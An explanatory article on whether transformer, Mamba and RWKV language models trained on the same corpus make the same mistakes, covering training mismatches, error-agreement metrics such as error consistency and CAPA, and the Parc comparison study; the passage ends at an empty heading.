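# Do transformers, state-space models and recurrent language models trained on the same data make the same mistakes?

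## What is held equal when different architectures are trained on the same text?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers have built these networks with several designs, called architectures, and have trained some of them on the same text. When two of these models fail on the same question, the cause may be the text they share or a similarity in how their networks work. The difference matters to anyone who uses one model to check another, because if the shared text causes most of the shared mistakes, switching to a different architecture will make the two models' mistakes only slightly more independent.

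All the models discussed here learn by next-token prediction. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, to raise the probability of the token that came next. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size. A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The corpus is the collection of text that a model trains on. A random seed fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the starting values of the parameters, so runs that differ only in seed produce slightly different models.

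### How an early word reaches a later prediction

The architectures differ mainly in how they carry information forward. For example, a good model should give "umbrella" a high probability as the next word in "Priya left her umbrella on the bus, so when it rained she had no". To do that, it has to use the fourth word when predicting the fifteenth (counting each word as one token and ignoring the comma).

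A transformer keeps an entry, consisting of a key and a value, for every word so far. At "no", each attention layer forms a query, $q$, and compares it with every stored key, $k_i$. It then averages the stored values, weighting the value of word $i$ in proportion to $e^{q \cdot k_i}$. If the query at "no" matches the key of "umbrella", the value of "umbrella" dominates the average. The nine words in between have not altered the entry for "umbrella". The drawback is that the number of entries grows with the text.

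Mamba has no such store. As Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, describe it, the model carries a state, a block of numbers whose size never changes, and updates it at every word. In the simplest case they work out, the update is

$$h_t = (1-g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t\,x_t$$

where $h$ is the state, $x_t$ is the current input and $g_t$ is a gate between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from $x_t$. A large gate at "umbrella" writes the word into the state, and small gates afterwards preserve it. With a gate of 0.02 at each of the next ten words, about 82% of what "umbrella" contributed is still there at "no". One word with a gate of 0.9 would cut the remainder to a tenth. And the gate at "umbrella" takes its value before the rain has made the word worth keeping.

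The full model holds several numbers per channel and lets the current input control what enters and leaves the state. Gu and Dao call this control selection. On an artificial task that required the model to reproduce 16 tokens scattered at random among filler, replacing a fixed update with a selective one raised accuracy from 18.3% to 97.0%.

*RWKV* (Peng, Alcaide and colleagues, 2023) introduced RWKV-4, a recurrent network that falls somewhere between the two. Like attention, it takes a weighted average of past values, but the weight of word $i$ at position $t$ is $e^{-(t-1-i)w + k_i}$, which shrinks with distance at a rate $w$. Each channel learns its own rate in training, and the rate is fixed after that. When the model reaches "no", the weight of "umbrella" is $e^{-9w+k_4}$. Over that distance, a channel with $w = 0.01$ keeps 91% of the original weight, while one with $w = 1$ keeps about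 0.01%. A large key $k_i$ can make up for some of the decay, but the words in the sentence can't change the rate. The model counts as recurrent because it can update the two sums used to compute the average one word at a time, without keeping a record of the individual words.

*Revenge of the Fallen?* (Michaelov, Arnett and Bergen, 2024) contrasts the architectures by their memory. A transformer has perfect access to every word in its context window, whereas Mamba and RWKV must compress the earlier text into a representation of fixed size. The first place to look for any effect of architecture on errors is therefore text where the answer depends on an exact word from much earlier. It is much less obvious why this difference should matter for a question such as the capital of a country, where the prompt is short and the answer has to come from training.

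### The Pile and the models trained on it

The three architectures are easiest to compare using models that were all trained on the Pile. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes this corpus, 825 GiB of mostly English text that EleutherAI, an open research group, assembled from 22 sources. Filtered web pages make up 18% of it by weight, biomedical articles 14% and one large collection of books 12%. It also includes scientific preprints, computer code, court opinions, patents, film subtitles and emails from the company Enron.

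The Pile also repeats some sources more than others. One full pass covers the filtered web pages once but English Wikipedia three times. Models of every architecture trained this way therefore share the repetitions as well as the documents, including three exposures per pass to any mistake in a Wikipedia article.

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, trained transformers of eight sizes on this corpus, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and saved 154 snapshots of each during training. Gu and Dao trained Mamba models from 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and Peng and colleagues trained RWKV-4 in six sizes from 169 million to 14 billion. The three sets differ slightly in other ways too, though researchers often treat architecture as the only difference.

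| | Pythia | Mamba | RWKV-4 | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | The Pile | The Pile | The Pile | Yes, if one avoids the deduplicated Pythia models |
| Tokenizer | GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX | Yes |
| Amount of text | 299.9 billion tokens | 300 billion | 330 billion | Roughly |
| Context length | 2,048 tokens | 2,048 | 1,024 | Pythia and Mamba only |
| Parameters, smallest shared size | 162 million | 129 million | 169 million | No |
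| Parameters, largest shared size | 2.78 billion | 2.77 billion | 2.98 billion | Pythia and Mamba, nearly |
| Training recipe | Adam optimizer, GPT-3's learning rates, 2-million-token batches | AdamW optimizer, five times GPT-3's learning rates, batches of 0.5 or 1 million tokens | Adam without weight decay, its own learning-rate schedule, an extra loss term | No |
| Order of the text | One published order for all sizes | Different batches | Different batches | No |

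Comparing a "deduped" Pythia model with Mamba changes the training data as well as the architecture. Biderman and colleagues trained every Pythia size twice, once on the Pile and once on a copy with near-duplicate documents removed. That copy holds only 207 billion tokens, so the second suite was trained on about one and a half passes through it.

The sources disagree on how much text RWKV was trained on. Gu and Dao give 300 billion tokens, the same as for Pythia and Mamba, but Peng and colleagues report 330 billion, a full pass through the Pile. Their figure is more reliable because the models are their own. They call the totals "close but not identical". Pythia was trained on 299.9 billion of the Pile's 334 billion tokens, so it missed about a tenth of the Pile, though part of that tenth presumably repeats documents it was trained on. This mismatch is small for most purposes, but it matters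 more for facts that appear in only a handful of documents.

Parameter counts mislead most for small models, and the problem has mostly gone away by 2.8 billion parameters. Mamba-130M has 20% fewer parameters than Pythia-160M, according to exact counts from Michaelov, Arnett and Bergen. But 77 million of Pythia-160M's 162 million parameters are in the tables that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens, which Biderman and colleagues advise leaving out when measuring a model's size.

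The recipe is the mismatch I would worry about least by name and most by size, if the aim is to isolate architecture.

 

At 1.4 billion parameters, the learning rate peaks at 0.0002 for Pythia and 0.001 for Mamba. The smaller Mamba models also updated their parameters every 0.5 million tokens, or roughly 600,000 times over the run, compared with 143,000 for Pythia. Gu and Dao's own experiments suggest that such choices can matter a lot. When they trained Hyena, another attention-free design, with the newer recipe used for Mamba and left its architecture unchanged, its loss improved by a large margin.

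### A better model or a different kind of model?

These mismatches lead to what might be called the capability problem. Gu and Dao report lower loss for Mamba than for Pythia at every size they compare. They measure perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 7 is about the uncertainty of choosing among seven equally likely tokens. The three sets of models share a tokenizer, so their perplexities on the Pile's validation text are comparable. The last column gives the difference in loss between Pythia and Mamba in nats, the unit of loss with natural logarithms.

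| Size | Pythia | Mamba | RWKV-4 | Mamba's lead over Pythia, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130–160 million | 29.64 | 10.56 | – | 1.03 |
| 370–410 million | 9.95 | 8.28 | – | 0.18 |
| 790 million–1 billion | 7.82 | 7.33 | – | 0.06 |
| 1.4–1.5 billion | 7.51 | 6.80 | 7.70 | 0.10 |
| 2.8–3 billion | 6.73 | 6.22 | 7.00 | 0.08 |

On LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage, Mamba-2.8B is right 69.2% of the time and Pythia-2.8B 64.7%. Even if Pythia missed every passage that Mamba misses, the two would differ on 4.5% of the passages. That difference would reflect only that Mamba is the stronger model, so a study would be wrong to attribute it to architecture.

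One way around this is to compare models that perform about equally well. Mamba-1.4B and Pythia-2.8B, for example, have perplexities of 6.80 and 6.73 on the Pile and score 64.9% and 64.7% on LAMBADA. But Pythia-2.8B has twice as many parameters, so this pair is mismatched in size instead. Which model is stronger can also depend on the measure. RWKV-3B has a higher (worse) perplexity on the Pile than Pythia-2.8B, yet it averages slightly better over Gu and Dao's six tests, 59.6% against 59.1%.

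A good part of Mamba's lead in the table likely comes from Pythia's older recipe and design details rather than from Mamba's state-space layers. The evidence is a separate set of small runs, with up to 1.3 billion parameters and far less text, in which Gu and Dao trained a transformer with the newer recipe and more modern components. Mamba only matched that transformer, whereas it had clearly beaten Pythia.

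The value of 29.64 for Pythia-160M is a separate puzzle because it implies a gap of 1.03 nats, far larger than in the other rows. In *Pythia-160m vs Pythia-160m-v0*, the user prshnthrv on the model-sharing site Hugging Face reported a perplexity of 12.92 for the same model on part of the Pile's test set. Gao and colleagues drew the test and validation sets at random from the same corpus, so the choice of set can hardly explain the 2.3-fold difference. Using 12.92 instead reduces Mamba's lead to 0.20 nats, which is in line with the next row.

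Numerical precision is a plausible cause. EleutherAI trained every Pythia size except 1B in fp16, a 16-bit number format, according to its notes on the models, as copied by the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms. The fp16 format cannot hold values much above 65,000, and a network that exceeds this limit can produce badly wrong probabilities. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, ran all their Pythia models in 32-bit precision because of a "known issue" with fp16.

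That is not proof, because the post by prshnthrv does not state a number format, and a separate evaluation in *Mamba State-Space Models Can Be Strong Downstream Learners* (2024) found a LAMBADA perplexity of 38.20 for Pythia-160M, almost the same as Gu and Dao's 38.10. Either both runs had the same numerical problem or Pythia-160M really is poor at LAMBADA. Until someone runs the model in both formats on the same text, the 29.64 figure should not be used as evidence about architecture.

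### Closer matches, and why hybrids raise the stakes

Later model sets remove some of these mismatches. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen trained the Parc models, small versions of all three architectures, on the same sequences at the same steps. The Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid allow a more recent comparison between a transformer and a hybrid, which combines attention layers with recurrent ones. NVIDIA trained a transformer, Mamba models and a hybrid, all with 8 billion parameters and the same hyperparameters, on up to 3.5 trillion tokens.

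The question matters in practice because developers now release hybrids at scale. Replacing most of a transformer's attention layers with recurrent ones saves memory on long texts, and may or may not change which mistakes the model makes. Average loss is a poor guide to whether it does, because two models with nearly the same loss can still mispredict different words. For example, Gu and Dao found that interleaving attention with Mamba layers improved the loss only slightly in their small runs, but the mistakes could still have changed.

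## How are shared errors measured, and how can they be credited to data or architecture?

Average scores don't show which questions a model missed, so studying shared mistakes requires comparing answers question by question. Suppose two models, A and B, answer the same 1,000 four-option questions.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 500 | 100 |
| A wrong | 100 | 300 (same wrong option on 180) |

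Both models are right 60% of the time. Researchers have several ways to turn these counts into a score for how similar the models' mistakes are. The scores differ widely because each leaves something out.

### Missing the same questions

Error consistency depends only on which questions each model gets right. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced it to compare image-recognition networks with each other and with people. The formula is

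$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

where $c_{obs}$ is the share of questions on which the models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{exp}$ is the share one would expect if their mistakes were independent. For accuracies $p_A$ and $p_B$, that expected share is $p_A p_B + (1-p_A)(1-p_B)$.

A and B are both right or both wrong on 800 questions, so $c_{obs}$ is 0.80. Chance alone would give 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. Error consistency is therefore (0.80 − 0.52)/0.48 = 0.58. A score of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means the models succeed and fail on exactly the same questions.

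In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret the number as a rate of copying. When two models are equally accurate, it equals the share of questions on which one model would have to copy the other's result, right or wrong, if it answered the rest independently. The table above is what one would expect if B had copied A's results on 58% of the questions.

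This reading fails when the models' accuracies differ, which is the capability problem again. If one model is right 90% of the time and another 60%, then on at least 30% of the questions one must be right and the other wrong. Their error consistency cannot exceed 0.29, even if the weaker model misses everything the stronger one misses. For Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B, whose LAMBADA scores are much closer, the limit is 0.90. If one model makes no mistakes and the other makes some, the score is always 0. Very easy and very hard tests are useless for this measurement.

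The score is also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 test items. For A and B, with 1,000 questions, a standard approximation gives a margin of about 0.05 either way. Scores of 0.58 for one pair of architectures and 0.55 for another would therefore be weak evidence that the second pair is more different. Klein and colleagues also rechecked well-known comparisons of vision models and found that many of the published differences were not statistically significant.

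Error consistency also doesn't measure whether two models gave the same wrong answer. A and B would score 0.58 whether they chose the same wrong option on all 300 questions they both missed or on none of them.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, fill this gap by measuring agreement only on the questions that both models miss. A and B give the same wrong answer on 180 of those 300 questions, so their agreement when both are wrong is 60%. If each model picked at random among the three wrong options, they would agree 33% of the time.

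That baseline depends on the number of answer options. One of the question sets that Kim and colleagues use has three to ten options per question, mostly ten, so random agreement would be only 12.7%. An agreement rate of 40% is therefore close to chance on a four-option test but about three times chance on that set.

The measure discards every question that at least one model gets right. If two models each miss 400 questions but have only ten of those misses in common, and give the same wrong answer on all ten, they score 100% even though their mistakes hardly overlap. On a test with two options per question, the score is always 100% because each question has only one wrong answer.

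The 33% baseline is also too low, because wrong options are rarely equally tempting. If one wrong option on each question attracts three quarters of all mistakes and the other two split the rest equally, two models with nothing else in common will agree on 59% of their shared misses, which is about the rate for A and B. A high rate may therefore reflect how the questions were written rather than a similarity between the models.

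Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combine the two ideas in a score called CAPA, short for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. It has the same overall form as error consistency:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c^p_{obs} - c^p_{exp}}{1 - c^p_{exp}}$$

The ingredients are different, though. If $p_A(o)$ and $p_B(o)$ are the probabilities that the two models give to option $o$ of question $x$, then

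$$c^p_{obs} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{o \in O_x} p_A(o)\,p_B(o)$$

$$c^p_{exp} = \bar p_A\,\bar p_B + (1-\bar p_A)(1-\bar p_B)\cdot\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{1}{|O_x|-1}$$

where $D$ is the set of questions, $|O_x|$ is the number of options for question $x$, and $\bar p_A$ is the average probability that model A gives to the correct option. The observed term is the chance of a match if one drew an answer at random from each model's probabilities. The expected term is the chance of a match between two unrelated models that are equally good on average and spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. That last assumption is the same one that makes the 33% baseline too low.

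When a study has only the models' chosen answers, each chosen option gets a probability of 1. For A and B, the observed agreement is then (500 + 180)/1,000 = 0.68 and the expected agreement is 0.36 + 0.16/3 = 0.413, so CAPA is (0.68 − 0.413)/0.587 = 0.45. This is lower than the error consistency of 0.58 because the 120 questions on which the models gave different wrong answers now count as disagreements. CAPA would be 0.66 if the models had chosen the same wrong option on all 300 shared misses, and 0.15 if they had never done so.

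Using the full probabilities makes the score more sensitive, but also makes it depend on the models' confidence. For example, a model might answer 70% of four-option questions correctly and always give 0.7 to its chosen option and 0.1 to each of the others. Its confidence would match its accuracy perfectly, but its CAPA when compared with itself would be only 0.26. If it chose the same answers but gave 0.97 to its chosen option and 0.01 to each of the others, the score would be 0.88.

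Goel and colleagues prove that CAPA always stays below 1. This matters when the models being compared differ in confidence, although Goel and colleagues do not regard it as a concern. They also found that base models, which have only learned to predict text, were about as confident as they should be on the study's multiple-choice questions, while instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow instructions, were overconfident. Two instruction-tuned models could therefore have a higher CAPA than two base models without sharing any more mistakes. Pythia, Mamba and RWKV-4 are all base models, so comparing them largely avoids this problem.

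### Comparing probabilities word by word

Two models can be compared on ordinary text, without any questions, by correlating the log-probabilities they gave to each word that came next. A Pearson correlation measures how well a straight line relates the two sets of values, and a Spearman correlation measures how well their rankings match.

A constant gap between two models' log probabilities doesn't affect their correlation. If one model gives every actual word half the probability that another gives it, the two correlate perfectly, even though the first model's loss is 0.69 nats higher. The correlation also ignores how each model distributes the remaining probability. Two models may both give 0.01 to "bus" when one's top prediction was "train" and the other's was "table".

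The larger problem is that models can correlate highly just because some words are easier to predict than others. Every competent model gives "States" a high probability after "the United" and gives the surname of a new character a low one. If this common difficulty accounts for 90% of the variance in each model's log-probabilities, the two will correlate at 0.90 even if the remaining variance is unrelated. A correlation of 0.90 therefore doesn't show by itself whether the models share any quirks.

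A better test is to remove what simple predictors explain and correlate what remains. Two candidate predictors come from Michaelov and colleagues, who correlated each with their models' log-probabilities, separately for each training seed. One is n-gram probability, estimated by counting how often a word follows the few words before it. The other is the similarity between word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place words with related uses close together. But n-gram counts come from a corpus, so removing what they explain may also remove some of the influence of the training data, which the comparison is partly meant to detect.

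### Crossing data with architecture

None of these scores shows where the agreement came from. To find out, one can vary the data and the architecture separately and compare all four combinations. The numbers below are invented error-consistency scores for models of equal accuracy.

| | Same architecture | Different architectures |
|---|---|---|
| Same data | 0.70 (two seeds) | 0.62 |
| Different data | 0.50 | 0.45 |

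Filling in the whole table takes eight models, two seeds for each combination of two architectures and two corpora. These form 28 pairs. Four pairs differ only in seed, and the other three cells contain eight pairs each.

The twins are necessary because a model compared with itself has an error consistency of 1, which doesn't show how much its mistakes depend on the random seed. The twins' agreement is the seed baseline, the practical ceiling for every other pair. In this example, changing the architecture while keeping the data gives a score of 0.62, which is well below 1 but 89% of the seed baseline.

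The baseline, meaning the error correlation between training runs of the same model, can be surprisingly low. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied language models that judge which of two responses is better. The errors of two versions of the same Qwen model, which differed only in the seed of an extra round of training, correlated at 0.36 to 0.39. The average across different models was 0.24, around two thirds of that baseline. The two Qwen versions started from the same trained network, so two runs from scratch might agree even less.

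Apart from architecture, the twins should also differ in the same ways as the models being compared. Twins of Pythia and Mamba should differ in both text order and starting values, because the two originals did. The Parc models all saw the text in the same order, so their twins should too. If those twins saw it in different orders, the baseline would include a source of disagreement absent from the comparison across architectures, and architecture would seem to matter less than it does.

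Starting from the twins, changing only the architecture lowers the score by 0.08, and changing only the data lowers it by 0.20. Changing both lowers it by 0.25, slightly less than the sum of 0.28, because of an interaction: the effect of one change depends on whether the other has already been made. If the architecture changes first, changing the data accounts for 0.17 of the 0.25 drop, or 68%. If the data changes first, it accounts for 0.20, or 80%. It would be reasonable to report data's share of the drop as 68% to 80%.

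But if the twins score 0.70 and the other three cells all score 0.45, changing either the data or the architecture removes all the extra agreement, so whichever is changed first gets 100% of the credit. This could happen if the extra shared mistakes arose only when a particular architecture was trained on particular documents, for example long passages that one kind of memory can learn to reproduce word for word and the other can't. Averaging the two orders would give each factor 50%, but that figure doesn't describe any situation, so it would be better to publish the four numbers.

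Even in the well-behaved case, the percentages divide up only the 0.25 drop in agreement. The remaining 0.45 is agreement between models that share neither architecture nor corpus. Reporting that "data causes 80% of shared errors" would therefore ignore most of the agreement in the table.

"Different" is also a matter of degree. Two corpora of web text may well share many documents, in which case the bottom row still includes some of the effect of shared data. Pythia and Mamba carry information forward in different ways, but they have much else in common, such as the tables that turn tokens into vectors. The overlap in documents makes data look less important than it is, and the overlap in components does the same for architecture.

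Most existing studies cover only some of the combinations of architecture and training data needed to separate their effects. In a close parallel to the language-model question, Geirhos and colleagues compared image-recognition networks with quite different designs, all trained on the ImageNet image collection. The highest error consistency, 0.79, was between a network with 121 layers and one with 18 layers and different connections. On images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, a recurrent network scored 0.71 with a standard non-recurrent network, whereas people scored only 0.33 with each other. Architecture evidently made little difference to which images these networks got wrong. But because they were all trained on ImageNet, the results cannot separate the effect of that data from the effect of the general design the networks share.

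Comparing many existing models doesn't separate the effects of data and architecture either. Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate the effects of sharing a developer and of sharing an architecture, and found that both raised agreement. But developers tend to reuse their data along with their designs, and many teams build on a model someone else has trained, so models that share an architecture often share data too. If a regression has no measure of the data, its estimate of the architecture's effect will include some of the data's effect.

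### Other reasons for matched models to agree

Question difficulty is the obvious candidate to explain the agreement that remains between models with nothing in common. Suppose that half of a test is easy and half is hard, and that two models each get 90% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones right, with independent mistakes within each half. Both models are right 60% of the time overall, like A and B, and their error consistency is 0.38. Differences in difficulty alone could therefore account for nearly two thirds of the 0.58 for A and B.

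The evidence so far suggests that item difficulty is not the main cause of shared errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, using items that 100 people had also labelled. The models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average. Kohli then shuffled each model's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar extent, which keeps the effect of difficulty but breaks any other link between models. The correlation fell to 0.06.

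Items that divide people may not be the ones that are hard for a language model, which weakens this test. Hossain and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring difficulty from the errors of other models. Adjusting for difficulty hardly changed the correlation among six leading commercial models on one dataset (0.465 before and 0.467 after) and lowered it from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. But if the other models learned from similar text, the items they get wrong will partly be those on which that text is misleading, so the adjustment also removes some of the effect of data. Neither method can measure exactly how much agreement is due to the questions, but it would be surprising if both missed a dominant effect of the questions.

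Wrong answer keys also create apparent shared errors, because two models that both give the right answer are both marked wrong.

The tokenizer that Pythia, Mamba and RWKV-4 share is another possible cause of their shared errors. If it turns "umbrella" into a single number that contains no information about the word's spelling, all three models are likely to have trouble counting the letters. Giving each model its own tokenizer would remove this cause but make their probabilities harder to compare.

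All the models also learn by next-token prediction, which rewards probable continuations, whether or not they are true. If most texts on a topic repeat a misconception, the best prediction is to repeat it too. Such a mistake may not come from the data alone, because a different training objective might have produced a different answer from the same documents.

Limits on computation can also cause shared errors. Each of these models has a fixed number of parameters and does a limited amount of work per token, so all of them will probably get a long multiplication wrong if they must answer in one step, whatever their training data.

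The remaining cause of shared errors is accurate prediction itself. Suppose that after a certain phrase, writers put "bus" 70% of the time and "train" 30% of the time. Two perfect models would both give these probabilities and choose "bus". Whenever the next word was "train", both would make the same mistake. Their error consistency on such cases would be 1, although neither has learned anything false. As models improve, they approach the same true distribution, so improvement alone should produce some agreement in their errors.

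"Same data" can mean the same documents or the same kind of text. One could separate the two by training models on two halves of the Pile with no documents in common. If models trained on different halves agreed less than models trained on the same half, the specific documents would be responsible for the difference. Any remaining agreement would come from the kind of text or from another shared cause. The distinction matters in practice because a developer can replace documents more easily than find a different kind of written English.

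Shared mistakes do not show that two models work the same way internally. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with two sorting methods that follow different steps but always produce the same output. They regard similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for concluding that two systems use the same strategy.

### What a correlation costs

The usual reason for consulting several models is that their errors should partly cancel. How much they cancel depends on the correlation. Let each of $n$ models make an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and let every pair of errors correlate at $r$. The variance of the average error has $n$ terms from the individual models and $n(n-1)$ terms from the pairs:

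$$\frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)r\sigma^2}{n^2} = \sigma^2\,\frac{1+(n-1)r}{n}$$

For $m$ independent models it would be $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent models that would do as well:

$$n_{eff} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Two models with $r = 0.5$ count as 1.33 independent models. Ten count as 1.82, and the total can't exceed $1/r = 2$ however many are added. Clemen and Winkler (1985) found more generally, in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

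When two models are equally accurate, the correlation between their errors equals their error consistency, so the scores in the invented two-by-two table can go directly into the formula. Two models with the same architecture and training data, which score 0.70, count as 1.18 independent models. Changing the second model's architecture raises this to 1.23, changing its data raises it to 1.33, and changing both raises it to 1.38. If the real scores are similar, a second architecture is worth adding but helps much less than a model with independent errors would.

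The formula assumes that all errors have the same variance, that every pair of errors has the same correlation, and that the errors are averaged. The equal-correlation assumption seems fairly harmless. The correlations between Kohli's nine models ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, and the formula gave 2.18 effective models. A method that uses the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, and doesn't require equal correlations, gave 2.16.

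Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, show that the variances also need not be equal if $r$ is replaced with the average covariance divided by the average variance. The result then holds on average over randomly chosen groups of models. But an error that all models make to the same degree on every item does not affect the correlation, because it does not vary, and averaging does not remove it.

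The restriction to averages matters most because people often treat the effective number as a measure of a group's quality. Li and colleagues found that the same 32 models had an effective number of about 2 when they scored answers as right or wrong, 2.3 to 3.8 when they measured how closely the models' combined answers matched the spread of human answers, and 4.2 to 6.5 when they measured the variety of the models' deviations from that spread. The effective number also does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote, as Hossain and colleagues warn. In their tests, three leading models from different companies had an effective number of only 1.41, yet their majority was right on 93% of the items. A panel of ten weaker judges had an effective number of 3.75 and was right on 60%.

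When one model is used to check another's answers, the original counts are more informative than any of these summaries. Of the 400 questions A gets wrong, B answers 100 correctly, gives a different wrong answer on 120 and gives the same wrong answer on 180. Treating every disagreement as a warning would catch 220 of A's 400 mistakes, or 55%. A checker with the same accuracy as B but independent mistakes would catch 87%.

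## Do the architectures give the same words the same probabilities?

The three architectures give words in ordinary English sentences nearly the same probabilities, at least among small models early in training. The best evidence comes from the Parc models (short for "parallel architecture"), which Michaelov, Levy and Bergen trained for this comparison. There are six models of each design, using Pythia with 160 million parameters, Mamba with 130 million and RWKV-4 with 169 million. All 18 were trained on OpenWebText, a corpus of English web pages, and used Pythia's tokenizer. Each model trained for 4,000 steps of about half a million tokens, or 2.1 billion tokens. The original Pythia-160M had processed that many after about 1,000 of its 143,000 steps.

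For each of six random seeds, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen trained one model of each architecture on the same sequences at the same steps. The seed determined both the order of the text and the starting weights, so the order matches only among the three models that share a seed. The training recipes still differ because the researchers kept each design's original settings where they could, which probably preserves some of the gap in learning rates between Pythia and Mamba.

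The test sentences came from FineWeb, another web corpus, and excluded any that appeared in the training data. The comparison uses the log-probabilities that every model gave to about 78,000 words, one picked at random from each sentence, no earlier than the fifth word. From step 80 onwards, by which point each model had been trained on only 42 million tokens, the log-probabilities correlated at 0.93 or more, both between architectures and between seeds of the same architecture.

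### How close is 0.93?

A correlation of 0.93 means that one model's log-probabilities account for about 86% of the variance in another's (0.93 squared). The models can still disagree greatly about single words. If the log-probabilities had a standard deviation of 3 nats (an assumed figure), the best straight-line guess at one model's value from the other's would typically be off by 1.1 nats, a factor of three in probability. For example, one model could give "umbrella" a probability of 3% and the other 1%.

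How much of that 14% is due to architecture depends on how closely models that differ only in their seeds correlate. If two Mamba models with different seeds correlated at 0.99, only 2% of the variance would be unshared, and nearly all the rest of the 14% would come from changing the architecture. If they correlated at 0.94, 12% would be unshared, and changing the architecture would add only about two percentage points. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen plot the correlations between individual models in an appendix, but the only figure they state is the overall lower bound of 0.93, which is consistent with either case.

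The Parc set is well suited to testing this. Its 18 models form 153 pairs: 45 have the same architecture but different seeds, 90 differ in both architecture and seed, and 18 have the same seed but different architectures. Comparing average agreement in the first two groups would isolate the effect of architecture (along with its recipe), since the models in every pair in those groups saw the text in different orders. If the 18 same-seed pairs agreed more than the 90, the extra agreement would come from training on the text in the same order.

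### Why these words favour agreement

The choice of test words raises the correlation. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen kept only sentences with no capital letter after the first word, which removed nearly all names of people and places. They also required every test word to be a single token for all the models in the study, which excluded words that a tokenizer splits, mostly rarer ones. Both rules make the comparison cleaner, but they remove many of the words on which models are likely to differ.

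Earlier work supports this suspicion. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2024) followed five runs of a small transformer that differed only in random seed, and found that the runs varied less on frequent tokens than on rare ones. A test made of common words should therefore produce higher correlations than running text, whatever the architectures.

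The contexts are also short, consisting only of the words before the test word in a single sentence. A fixed-size state should seldom have trouble holding that much, so the figure of 0.93 can't be assumed to hold for long documents.

### From word frequency to five-word sequences

The high agreement at step 80 is less surprising given what the models have learned by then. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen tried to predict each model's log-probabilities from three simple quantities they call heuristics.

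The first is word frequency, or how common the word is in the corpus. The second is 5-gram probability, or how likely the word is given the four words before it. In the sentence about Priya, the 5-gram probability of "umbrella" at the end depends on how often "umbrella" follows "rained she had no". If that five-word sequence never occurs in the corpus, the estimate uses "she had no umbrella" instead and multiplies the result by 0.4. It keeps dropping the first word and multiplying by 0.4 until it finds a match or only "umbrella" is left.

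The third quantity, similarity to context, measures how similar the test word's vector is to the average vector of all the words before it. In the example, "rained" and the earlier "umbrella" would both raise the score, though the earlier "umbrella" is too far back for the 5-gram to use.

They then fitted a regression at each saved point in training:

$$\log p \approx b_0 + b_1 \log p_1 + b_5 \log p_5 + b_s\, s$$

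where $p$ is the model's probability for the word, $p_1$ is its frequency, $p_5$ is its 5-gram probability and $s$ is its similarity to the context. They rescaled all the variables to have the same spread, so the sizes of $b_1$, $b_5$ and $b_s$ are comparable.

Training passed through three phases. In the first, the weight on word frequency rose sharply from about zero and the weight on similarity rose with it, while the 5-gram weight stayed flat or dipped slightly below zero. In the second, the frequency weight fell and the 5-gram weight climbed. In the third, the weights began to settle. The simple correlations show the same progression in finer steps. Each model's predictions matched the frequencies of single words best at first, then those of two-word sequences, then three-word sequences, and so on up to five.

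All three architectures went through these phases, as did every other model in the study, including Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. Only the timing varied. Larger Pythia models generally entered each phase earlier than smaller ones, but with GPT-2, an older transformer, the larger of two sizes entered them later.

The order of the phases makes sense for any network that learns to predict text. Learning word frequencies lowers the loss a lot and requires no memory of the context. Learning two-word sequences requires only the current word, and learning five-word sequences requires only the last four. Architectures that differ in how they carry information over long distances therefore have little opportunity to predict different probabilities during these phases.

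Michaelov, Levy and Bergen report that the three heuristics explain up to 98% of the variance in the models' log-probabilities. This figure, the study's best known, comes from this early stage. The fit peaked at between 86% and 98%, depending on the model, when word frequency had its greatest influence, so the 98% describes a model that has learned little more than which words are common. The fit then fell quickly, though it stayed above 50% even for the largest models.

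Michaelov, Levy and Bergen think the models over-predict frequent words, which would be an error the architectures share. In their regression, word frequency still has a positive weight late in training, even after accounting for 5-gram probability. The regression alone doesn't prove over-prediction. Most five-word sequences are rare or missing in any corpus, so 5-gram estimates are noisy, and with noisy estimates the regression would give frequency a positive weight even for a perfect predictor.

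The architectures may also share mistakes because they favour words related to the context. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen cite an experiment in which putting the word "airplane" in front of "I want to become a ..." made BERT, a transformer that fills in blanks, more likely to supply "pilot". The same preference for related words appears in the Parc regressions for Mamba and RWKV-4, although the study did not test whether it leads the three architectures to the same wrong words.

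### What remains after removing the heuristics

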